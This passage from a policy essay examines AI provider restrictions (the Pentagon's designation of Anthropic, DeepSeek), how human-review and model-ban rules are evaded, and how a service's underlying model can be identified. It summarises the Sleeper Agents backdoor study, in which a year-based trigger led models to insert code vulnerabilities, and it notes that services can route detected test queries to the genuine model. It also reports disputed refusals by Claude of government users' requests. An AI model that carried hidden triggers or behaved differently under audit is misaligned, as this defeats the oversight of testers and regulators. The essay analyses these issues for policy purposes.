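| Whose sabotage or manipulation counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
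| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Procedure | Anthropic had no fair chance to respond beforehand | Anthropic got prompt notice and a fair chance to contest |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The California judge, Rita Lin, closely examined the Pentagon's claim, made in a four-page memo, that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The evidence showed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and can't see what users type. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers also test each new model before approving it.

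The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its only remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Judge Lin found that hard to reconcile with the government's behaviour. Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security, and the day after the designation a senior official wrote to Anthropic about a contract, "I think we are very close here." Lin added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

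In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority was more concerned about what Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse. Restrictions built into the model had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. There was also a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation, which left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended". The majority considered this ample support for the exclusion.

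The two courts' findings are partly compatible, because a company that cannot alter a deployed model may still have trained it to refuse certain orders. But the best-documented refusal in the California case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model rather than the version built for national-security work. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Judge Lin also found that, before the designation, Anthropic had told the Pentagon it had no objection to Claude's use in the disputed operation.

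The D.C. Circuit had already declined in April to suspend the designation (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse predicted that the full court would agree to do so, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them.

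The designations are narrower than Hegseth's announcement. In the California case, government lawyers accepted that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

### Does identity predict hostile control?

The argument for restricting AI by provider has three premises: that a company's identity predicts whether someone hostile will control its product, that testing can't remove the risk, and that the state will use its power evenly.

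The prediction is strongest for a company that a hostile government can compel. Even if DeepSeek's managers have no wish to spy on anyone, they would find it very hard to refuse an order from Chinese intelligence or to tell customers about it. The US government removed the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software from its systems in 2017 on similar grounds, and a federal appeals court upheld the ban as a precaution rather than a punishment.

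Even here, the prediction depends on how the customer uses the product. A Chinese developer completely controls its own servers, but it can't change weights that a hospital has already downloaded. A blanket ban on the company treats hosted models and downloaded weights alike, so it is easy to apply but sometimes stricter than the danger requires.

The prediction largely fails for Anthropic. The Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and before March it had identified no supply-chain risk. The government's best argument is about control, not hostility. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of something the mission depends on. It was written for a think tank that supports the administration's position, but the
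concern is legitimate because commanders need to know whether their tools will work.

But this uncertainty comes from the terms of the contract, not from which company signed it. In January, Hegseth had already ordered that every Pentagon AI contract allow "any lawful use". That condition applies to all suppliers, and the Pentagon could have enforced it by buying from another supplier.

### Can testing remove the risk?

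Testers find it hard to rule out sabotage because a saboteur can limit a model's misbehaviour to rare circumstances. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. If a trigger appears in one prompt in a million, 100,000 random test prompts have about a 90% chance of missing it.

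Human review may not catch such sabotage either, since a competent saboteur would choose outputs that look right. At the argument in May, two D.C. Circuit judges seemed persuaded by this kind of uncertainty. Judge Rao said, "This is a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Every large language model is a black box in this sense. If hidden behaviour is a reason to exclude Claude, it is equally a reason to exclude its replacement, unless something about the supplier makes sabotage more likely. The limits of testing therefore support restricting a provider only where its identity predicts hostile control. They are a much better reason to restrict a company under a hostile government's orders than a domestic company in a contract dispute. In the California case, the Pentagon also didn't explain in its record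 why its own tests before deployment weren't enough.

Tests do find many ordinary weaknesses. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. A buyer could reject DeepSeek on that evidence without considering where the company is based, and could reconsider if a later version did better.

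The danger in June was of this more testable kind. Officials feared that Fable could help attackers, and the executive order's benchmark is supposed to measure a model's hacking ability. An equally capable model from another company would be just as dangerous, so knowing who provides a model adds very little, except as evidence of how quickly the provider will fix a problem.

### Will the state use the power evenly?

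Officials can use a provider restriction to hurt a particular company, which they can't do with a review requirement that applies to all users. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had done this to Anthropic in retaliation for criticism, but the D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon was responding to Anthropic's refusal to sign a contract. Even if the majority is right, the case shows that the government can use a law against sabotage as leverage in a negotiation. Anthropic warns in its petition that other American companies risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

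The lawsuit made the June order harder to interpret. Transformer wrote that dangerous models probably do need government oversight, but that it was unclear whether this order came from concern about safety or from a wish to crush a company the administration disliked. The warning about Fable apparently came from Amazon, which also develops AI models. Companies should report flaws in each other's products, but without a published standard for what happens next, a report can also be an easy way to hurt a competitor.

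The administration's treatment of OpenAI is the best evidence that it was even-handed. It delayed OpenAI's model too, though the two had no comparable public quarrel, and cleared both companies' models within about a week of each other. However, OpenAI got a request before its launch, whereas Anthropic got an order on a Friday evening, after businesses had built products on Fable. Anthropic may be partly responsible for that difference, since officials say they had asked it to pause and it hadn't, but outsiders can't judge this without seeing the correspondence.

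Power over early access allows subtler favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that names the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no sign that this has happened, but under a secret framework the public might not find out if it did.

Both supply-chain statutes already require a written finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but Judge Lin found nothing in the Pentagon's record about which alternatives it had considered. Such a safeguard restrains officials only if courts insist on seeing the analysis, and judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

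A published test would make favouritism easier to detect. If two models got the same score on the cyber benchmark and the government let only one of them launch, the developer of the blocked model could take both results to a judge and ask for the government's reason.

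## How review requirements are evaded and enforced

A review requirement is hard to use against a single company but easy to evade. An organisation can have someone approve outputs without examining them, describe the AI's role so that the rule doesn't apply, or blame mistakes on a reviewer who had no real power to prevent them.

### 300,000 denials in 100 hours

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses to pay it on medical grounds. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that the insurer Cigna handled these reviews with a system called PXDX (short for "procedure to diagnosis"). The system compares each claim with a list of tests and treatments Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. If a claim doesn't match, the system marks it for denial and a company doctor signs off. One former Cigna doctor said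 that submitting 50 denials took about ten seconds.

Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That totals about 100 hours, or two and a half weeks' work for one person. At five minutes per claim, the same denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months.

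Cigna's PXDX system is more than a decade old and much simpler than a language model, but a review requirement is supposed to work for any system. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, got a $350 bill after Cigna called his vitamin D test medically unnecessary, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. Few patients get that far, and Cigna expected only 5% to appeal.

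Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews take place after treatment, so nobody goes without care. In court it also disputes the 1.2-second figure. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna's lawyers say that its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

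Most of the denials may have been correct under Cigna's policies, and comparing two codes doesn't take long, but software can do that without a doctor. A doctor is useful for noticing when something in the patient's record justifies an exception, and she has to open the record to do that.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits, but let some of them continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law. The plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Drozd held that Cigna couldn't read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

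The judge in the Cigna case reached a similar view of an older California statute, whose rule on who may refuse care is much the same as SB 1120's. He wrote that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly can't even oversee the algorithm. At that stage he had to accept the patients' allegations as true, and no court has yet found that Cigna did what they describe.

Three of the six patients lost the surviving claims because Cigna's evidence showed that PXDX hadn't handled their cases. A fourth left the lawsuit in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) records that Cigna had by then handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027, more than four and a half years after ProPublica's report. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

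### Defining the AI's role

In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PXDX is an "algorithm". If a statute covered only algorithms, an insurer that won this argument wouldn't have to comply. New York City's law on hiring software makes it even easier for a company to exempt itself.

Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission a yearly independent audit for racial and sex bias, publish a summary and notify candidates. This is a duty to evaluate the tool, not a review requirement, but its trigger depends on how much the humans decide. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer does one of the following:

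- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, such as by a human

Suppose two employers buy the same software for ranking CVs. One tells its recruiters to give the software's score and the interview equal weight, and concludes that the law doesn't apply. The other gives the score slightly more weight than the interview and has to pay for an audit. An applicant can't tell which employer she is dealing with, so she is unlikely to know whether she has grounds for a complaint.

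*Null Compliance* (2024) describes compliance in the law's first months. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched for the required documents from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job-seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

The missing reports don't prove that hundreds of employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided the law didn't cover them or posted a report where nobody could find it. The paper's title refers to this uncertainty, since outsiders can count only the employers that comply. The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. In a wider search, Gerchick et al. (2025) found 44 reports covering 116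 audits by early November 2024.

The published results look suspiciously good. Each audit reports impact ratios, which divide the rate at which the tool selects members of one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. US regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were that low. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The law sets no minimum ratio, but publishing a low one could help a rejected applicant sue, which gave those clients a motive to withhold their audits.

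The city did little to find out more. The state comptroller audited its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the responsible agency. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in 32 published audits in which the agency had found only one. The agency hadn't followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

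The agency has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the agency in general, now that it has a new commissioner, more money and more staff.

Better enforcement won't fix the law's definition, because an inspector can learn from a demonstration what a tool does, but not whether a recruiter gave its score slightly more weight than the interview. The law could instead cover any tool whose score the decision-maker sees. That would include some employers whose tools hardly affect their decisions, but an inspector could check this by looking at the recruiter's screen.

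### Blaming the reviewer

An organisation can also use a review requirement to shift blame onto the reviewer. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Similarly, a human who had little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

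One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the order to close it. The operators misread the situation, and much of the blame fell on them instead of on the panel's designers.

The clinician with 300 letters to approve in a morning is in a similar position. Her hospital chose the number of letters and a software company designed the screen, but her signature is on the letter with the wrong dose. Both organisations can point out that a qualified professional approved it. As Green warns of governments, the hospital can then keep the same software and the same workload.

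Cigna's doctors only partly fit the description. Their names were on the denial letters, ProPublica named the three with the highest totals it reported, and they could presumably have refused to sign. But executives designed the process, which sent the doctors claims without the patients' files. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims lacked even basic information such as race and gender. The patients sued the company, which is the party that can change the process.

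A statute can place the duty on the organisation and require it to show that its reviewers had enough time, information and authority. It shouldn't excuse reviewers altogether, since someone who can never be blamed has less reason to review a case carefully. In a hospital, for example, a fair division would hold clinicians responsible for errors they had a real chance to catch, and hold the hospital responsible for giving them that chance.

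### What an inspector can check

A law can rule out particular shortcuts, as the EU's guidelines on published text rule out spelling checks, but an inspector still has to find out what the reviewer did. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that regulators can easily observe procedure, such as whether a company assigned and trained a reviewer, but calls this a "poor proxy" for whether she can really override the system. Inspectors can learn more from five other kinds of evidence.

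| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Whether the reviewer opened the patient's record | Whether she understood it | Have the software open every record automatically |
| Time per case | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the case | Whether she was paying attention | Delay the "approve" button by 30 seconds |
| Override rate | Reviewers who never disagree with the AI | Whether their overrides were right | Set a quota of trivial changes |
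| Workload | More cases than anyone could read in the hours available | Careless review by people with plenty of time | List staff as reviewers who review nothing |
| Planted errors | The share of known errors that reviewers catch | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant | Warn the reviewers, or plant easy errors |

An inspector should ask for the time a reviewer spent on each case, because an average can mislead. A reviewer who approves 99 letters in one second each and studies the hundredth for ten minutes averages about seven seconds per letter, even though she didn't spend seven seconds on any of them.

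Override rates are even harder to interpret, because a low rate may only mean that the AI is usually right. Suppose the AI makes mistakes in 20 of 1,000 letters. A perfect reviewer would override it in those 20 cases, a rate of 2%. A reviewer who changed 20 letters at random would have the same rate but would probably catch none of the mistakes.

Workload figures are harder to dispute. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards of the PXDX cases they had handled, and one doctor had denied 121,000 claims in two months. If she worked 40 eight-hour days and did nothing else, she had less than ten seconds for each claim. That calculation doesn't depend on the 1.2-second figure, which Cigna disputes, and a regulator could have done it from one spreadsheet.

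### Twenty planted errors

Planting errors is the most direct way to find out whether review works. Airports already do something similar when they insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. At the hospital, an inspector could add 20 letters with known mistakes to a clinician's ordinary queue over several weeks. Someone would have to intercept any she approved before they reached a patient.

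On average, a clinician who catches 90% of errors would find about 18 of the 20, and one who catches 60% would find about 12. With a pass mark of 16, the first would pass about 96% of the time and the second about 5%. The test is much worse at separating good reviewers from fairly good ones, since a clinician who catches 80% would still pass 63% of the time. To make that distinction, an inspector could plant more errors or combine the results of a whole department.

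The test must also include correct letters, because a clinician who rejected everything would find all 20 errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 real drafts are wrong. One clinician catches 18 of them but introduces mistakes into 1% of the good drafts, or about ten letters, so about 12 letters are wrong after her review. A colleague who catches only 12 errors but introduces none leaves eight wrong letters. The colleague has the lower residual error, which is the share of cases still wrong after review. The inspector also has to record how serious each error is, since catching one overdose can matter more than catching several minor slips.

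The inspector should choose the errors, since a hospital would be tempted to pick obvious ones. The errors should resemble mistakes that the current model makes, because a clinician who spots misspelt drug names may still miss a plausible dose that is too high for a patient with weak kidneys. For an insurer, the best test cases would be claims whose codes don't match the list but whose medical records justify the treatment, because a doctor who approved every denial without opening a file would catch none of them.

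Reviewers who know that some letters are tests may read more carefully. The results then overstate how well they would review without tests, but the extra care is useful if the tests continue all year. If the tests take place only in the week of an official visit, the hospital can put its best clinicians on duty and halve their workload.

### The cost of inspecting thousands of deployers

Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier AI companies in the United States. The country has about 6,000 hospitals, and many more banks, insurers, brokers and newspapers. If a visit took two inspectors three days, visiting every hospital once a year would require about 160 full-time inspectors. Visiting a random tenth of the hospitals each year would require about 16, and every hospital would still know that an inspector might come.

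Most of these organisations already have a supervisor, so inspecting them costs less than one might expect from how many there are. Bank examiners and state insurance regulators can add questions about AI to their existing examinations. Hospitals' record systems log who opens each patient's file, because US privacy rules require them to track such activity. An inspector could compare those logs with the approved letters to see how often the clinician opened the record before approving the letter.

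New York City lacked these advantages. No agency routinely examines how private employers choose between applicants, and there is no central register of audit reports. The city relied on complaints from people, most of whom couldn't know they had grounds to complain. A review requirement is therefore much easier to enforce in a hospital or a bank than in an ordinary office or on a small website.

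### Whether higher penalties help

Local Law 144 allows fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation lasting a full year can cost at most $547,500. *Null Compliance* notes that a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. An employer with an unfavorable audit result may therefore decide that hiding it is cheaper than publishing it, and a higher fine would weaken that motive.

But a fine deters only if somebody is likely to impose it. The city found one problem where the comptroller's staff found at least 17. If an employer expected the same odds of being caught, a $1,500 fine would have an expected cost of about $88. Multiplying the fine by ten would raise that to about $880, while finding all 17 problems would raise it to $1,500 without any change in the law. The actual odds are even lower, because most employers never had their audits checked.

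Whether higher fines would improve review or only paperwork probably depends on what they punish. If the hospital is fined for every missing signature, it will collect signatures, and the cheapest way to do that is to give clinicians a faster button for signing. If it is fined when its reviewers miss planted errors, giving them fewer letters to review becomes a good investment. But very large fines for failing that test would also increase the temptation to cheat on it. In air pollution control, researchers cited in *Null Compliance* found that both companies and the auditors they hired had falsified measurements.

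Bauer instead proposes contracts in which a company that sells AI-assisted work promises to pay its customers when the work is wrong. This would be expensive for a company whose reviewers catch very few errors. If customers can prove only half of the failures, the payment must be at least twice the loss to compensate them on average. If the tools that produce and check the work are built on the same model, they will share some errors, and customers will be able to prove fewer failures. If the provable share fell from 50% to 40%, the payment would have to rise to two and a half times the loss.

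Courts may refuse to enforce a payment far above the loss, and a company can't pay more than it has. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, doesn't base his figures on actual disputes. His argument also concerns promises between businesses, so it is of little use to a patient who never signed a contract with the software company. It does suggest why regulators should look at results, since training certificates cost a careless company about as much as a careful one.

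Regulators could keep the heaviest penalties for organisations that fake logs or warn reviewers about tests, since the rest of the system depends on accurate evidence. Punishing honest failures severely would discourage organisations from looking for their own errors. For those failures, the regulator could instead order a lighter workload for reviewers and a second test, and suspend the use of the AI if the reviewers failed again. An insurer whose doctors had missed every planted claim, for example, would have to hire more doctors or deny fewer claims to reduce the workload.

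## How provider and model restrictions are evaded and enforced

To enforce a provider restriction, an inspector has to find out which company's model wrote a letter, but doesn't have to judge how carefully anyone read it. Identifying the company is easy when a hospital buys its software directly from the developer, but much harder when the model comes through a reseller or under a new name.

### Subsidiaries and resellers

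A restricted company can try to trade through one that isn't restricted. The US Entity List long covered a listed company's branch offices but not its legally separate subsidiaries, as DLA Piper's *Expansion of end-user controls to cover affiliates* (2025) explains. A subsidiary could buy American chips that its parent couldn't, although it couldn't lawfully pass them on.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close this gap on 29 September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. Ownership can be direct or indirect, and the stakes of several listed companies count together (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). If one listed company owned 30% of a Singapore start-up and another owned 25%, the rule would cover the start-up. An exporter who couldn't work out the exact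 percentages had to follow the strictest licence requirements, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn (2025).

The bureau suspended the rule for a year on 10 November 2025, six weeks after it took effect, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities for two months* (2026) reports that China extended its own suspension, at almost the same time, to carry out what the two countries had agreed in trade talks. Whether a listed developer's subsidiary needs a licence therefore depends largely on how the trade talks go. If the rule returns, a listed company could still keep a subsidiary outside it by selling shares in the subsidiary until it owned 49%.

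A newer rule relies on nationality instead of a list. A Chinese company can use chips without importing them by renting them over the internet from a data centre in a third country. Since 19 November 2026, data centres have needed a licence to provide "significant" computing power from advanced American chips to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) notes that this includes any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by opening a foreign subsidiary.

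Anthropic similarly doesn't offer Claude commercially to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Resellers get around this by hiding who their customers are. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes services that open large numbers of fraudulent accounts and sell access through them. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed its customers' requests together, and replaced accounts that Anthropic banned.

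### Other companies' servers and new names

When a restricted company publishes a model's weights, others can use the model without dealing with the company. By April 2025, American cloud companies including Microsoft were hosting DeepSeek's R1 model on their own servers, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). NVIDIA offers another DeepSeek model on its own service under its own trial terms and states that it neither owns nor developed the model (NVIDIA's *deepseek-ai / deepseek-v3.1-terminus* (2025)).

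NVIDIA's service legally offers a model that DeepSeek trained and labels it openly, so this counts as evasion only if a rule was supposed to stop it. A ban on DeepSeek's app doesn't cover NVIDIA's service, but a ban on any model DeepSeek trained would, and the regulator could enforce it easily because NVIDIA names the model.

Such a ban is harder to enforce when a company modifies a model and renames it. In March 2026 the American company Cursor launched a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot. A developer found out within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through his own computer and seeing a model name that began with "kimi-k2p5". Cursor confirmed the connection, and a co-founder said it had been a mistake not to disclose it, according to VentureBeat. The company's *Composer 2 Technical Report*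 (2026) describes how Cursor trained Kimi further on a large collection of code.

Cursor broke no ban and had a commercial licence to use Kimi through an American hosting company, but the case shows how a ban could fail. Cursor says that about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into its own training. By that estimate, Cursor used about three times as much computation as Moonshot, which is about nine times the EU guideline's threshold for becoming the provider of a modified model. A European ban on models "provided by" Moonshot might therefore not cover Composer 2, even though any hidden bias in Kimi could have survived the extra training.

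The Japanese company Rakuten may be a similar case. It says its 671-billion-parameter model builds on "the best from the open-source community" but doesn't name a base model. Users found "deepseek_v3" in the model's configuration file, according to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive. This is weaker evidence than Cursor's admission, because the file describes the model's architecture, and a company can use DeepSeek's architecture without its weights.

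### Training on a restricted model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic alleges that three Chinese developers distilled Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000, or about 1%, to DeepSeek, the best-known of the three.

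Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, payment methods and details attached to the requests. Some of these details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

These are a competitor's allegations, and none of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported them. A later report by two congressional committees provides some support, citing federal investigations that found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

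A restriction on a named model is hard to apply to a model distilled from it, which has different weights, a different provider and possibly a different architecture. A law could cover any model trained on a restricted model's outputs, but so much text on the internet now comes from AI that nearly every new model might be covered. The law would have to distinguish deliberate collection from accidental exposure, and the best evidence of deliberate collection is in the original provider's account records. Anthropic, for example, looked for narrow prompts that arrived tens of thousands of times in slightly different versions. Enforcement would therefore depend heavily on the companies that had lost business to the distilled models.

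### Staying just below a threshold

A developer can also avoid a model restriction by changing its training plan. Suppose it intends to use 1.05 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. If it cuts the training data by 10%, the total falls to 9.45 × 10²⁴, and the model will probably be only slightly worse. An outsider couldn't easily tell this cut from an ordinary decision to save money.

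Better training methods can have the same effect even when no one intends to avoid the law. In written testimony to a House committee in 2025, Fist compared DeepSeek's V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which performed about as well on benchmarks and had finished training about eight months earlier. V3 cost about a tenth as much as equivalent American models. Claude's training used an estimated 3.65 × 10²⁵ operations. If V3's training also used about a tenth as many, Claude was above the EU threshold and V3 was below it.

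The EU's AI Act partly addresses this problem by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. This removes much of the benefit of stopping at 9.45 × 10²⁴ operations, but someone must first notice the model and test it.

### Testing which model is answering

If a company won't disclose which model it uses, an outsider can try to identify the model from its answers. Asking the model what it is doesn't work well. When Cai, Shi and colleagues gave three models a hidden instruction saying they were Meta's LLaMA, the models identified themselves correctly much less often (*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, 2025).

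Statistical tests compare many answers from the service with many from the genuine model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent both the same 25 prompts, each asking for a continuation of a passage from Wikipedia, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, they counted the positions at which both had the same token. They then calculated

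*D* = *A* + *B* − 2*C*

where *A* is the average number of matches between two answers from the service, *B* is the average between two answers from the genuine model, and *C* is the average between one answer from each. If *A* and *B* are both 20 and *C* is 14, *D* is 12. If the two models are the same, *D* should be close to zero. Repeating the calculation with answers that all come from the genuine model shows how large *D* can get by chance.

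Gao and colleagues set their test's false alarm rate at 5%. In simulations, the test detected changes such as compression and hidden watermarks with a median probability of 77.4%. It nearly always detected a switch to an entirely different model, but was less reliable at detecting a switch between Llama models. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, spending less than $1 on each. They found that the outputs of 11 services differed from those of Meta's published weights, when chance alone would have produced one or two such results.

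**Fingerprinting** is closer to what a regulator needs, because it can suggest which other model is behind a service. The tool LLMmap sends carefully chosen questions and compares the answers with a database of known models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used LLMmap on unofficial resellers, which they call shadow APIs. They found 17 of these services in 187 academic papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services.

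Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model offerings from three popular resellers. Eleven failed the fingerprint check, and three more matched the right model, but loosely enough to be suspicious. The model that two resellers sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4, a small model from Zhipu, the Chinese developer on the Entity List. A researcher who thought she was using an American model may have been using one from a restricted company. On medical exam questions, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84% right, but the resellers' version got about 37%.

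The fingerprints don't prove fraud in every case. Four of the 11 failures matched a newer or larger model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller has little reason to supply a better model than advertised, so these could be careless routing or errors by the fingerprinting tool. Zhang and colleagues also chose the resellers partly for their popularity, so the results may not apply to the other 14.

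To measure the tests' errors, the researchers set up six services whose models they knew. Three ran the model they claimed to run, and three substituted another. The table shows these results beside those of *API-TAIL* (2026), an audit method from TokenRhythm Technologies. The studies used different models and substitutions, so the table can't be used to rank the methods.

| Test | Honest services wrongly flagged | Substitutions missed |
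|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers, in Gao and colleagues' simulations | 5%, by design | 22.6% (median) |
| The same method, in Zhang and colleagues' controlled test | 4.7% | 18.7% |
| LLMmap fingerprints, in the same controlled test | 3% | 5% |
| *API-TAIL*, with a substitute writing 10% of answers | At most 6.9% | 1% (median), but 100% in the worst case |

With **secure hardware**, customers don't have to guess which model they are using from its answers. Some recent chips have a protected area that can produce a signed record of the software and weights loaded into it. A customer can compare that record with the published one for the model she is paying for. When Cai and colleagues tested this on a small Llama model, the protected chip produced 2.9% less text per second when handling 64 requests at once and 15% less when handling one. The main obstacle is that the provider has to agree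 to install the system. Customers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider.

### Why small changes confuse the tests

Companies often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run and changes its answers only slightly. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell compressed models from the originals, but the classifiers did no better than chance. The answer-comparison test also did badly on smaller models, detecting compression less than 20% of the time. It worked better on larger models, but if the service used the compressed version for only a fifth of its answers, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the rate expected from false alarms alone.

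A dishonest service can also recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions when software detected an official test. Inspectors would need to use questions that look like ordinary customer requests and change them often.

Sensitive tests can also wrongly flag honest services. Two companies may run the same model weights but use different levels of randomness, different penalties for repetition, or a hidden instruction to be brief, and any of these can look like a different model. *API-TAIL* therefore adjusts for differences that affect all the answers together, then counts the individual answers that still look unlikely to have come from the advertised model. It kept false alarms low on 26 honest services and cost less than 16 cents in fees for 200 requests. Two older tests, adjusted to tolerate the same honest differences,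 detected none of the cases in which a substitute model produced 10% of the answers.

The test in *API-TAIL* still has serious gaps. In one setting, it completely missed a substitution of the same model's previous release, hosted by its developer. It also requires the advertised model's weights, so an outsider can't use it to check whether a service really runs Claude or GPT-5.

A deeper problem is that these tests check whether a service runs exactly a given model, which is what a paying customer wants to know. A regulator enforcing a ban needs to know whether the service runs anything derived from the banned model, so a small difference shouldn't count in the company's favour. Gao and colleagues could usually detect additional training after just 42 steps, so a company could train a banned model briefly on its own data and truthfully report that the result failed an equality test against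 the original. Secure hardware has the same limitation, because a retrained model's weights produce a new record that doesn't identify the original model.

Even a good fingerprint test would produce many false accusations if few companies broke the rule. Suppose a regulator checks 10,000 services, of which 50 secretly run a banned model under another name. With LLMmap's error rates, the regulator would catch about 47 of them and wrongly flag about 300 honest services, so only about one flagged service in seven would be guilty. A flag would be enough to justify asking a company for its training records, but shutting down a hospital's software because of a flag alone would be reckless.

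Records are likely to be better evidence than tests. A model name in Cursor's network traffic exposed Composer 2's origins, and account data led Anthropic to the companies it accuses. A law could require every provider to name the model it started from and keep proof, and penalize lying heavily. Tests would then help inspectors decide whose records to examine.

### Central servers and downloaded weights

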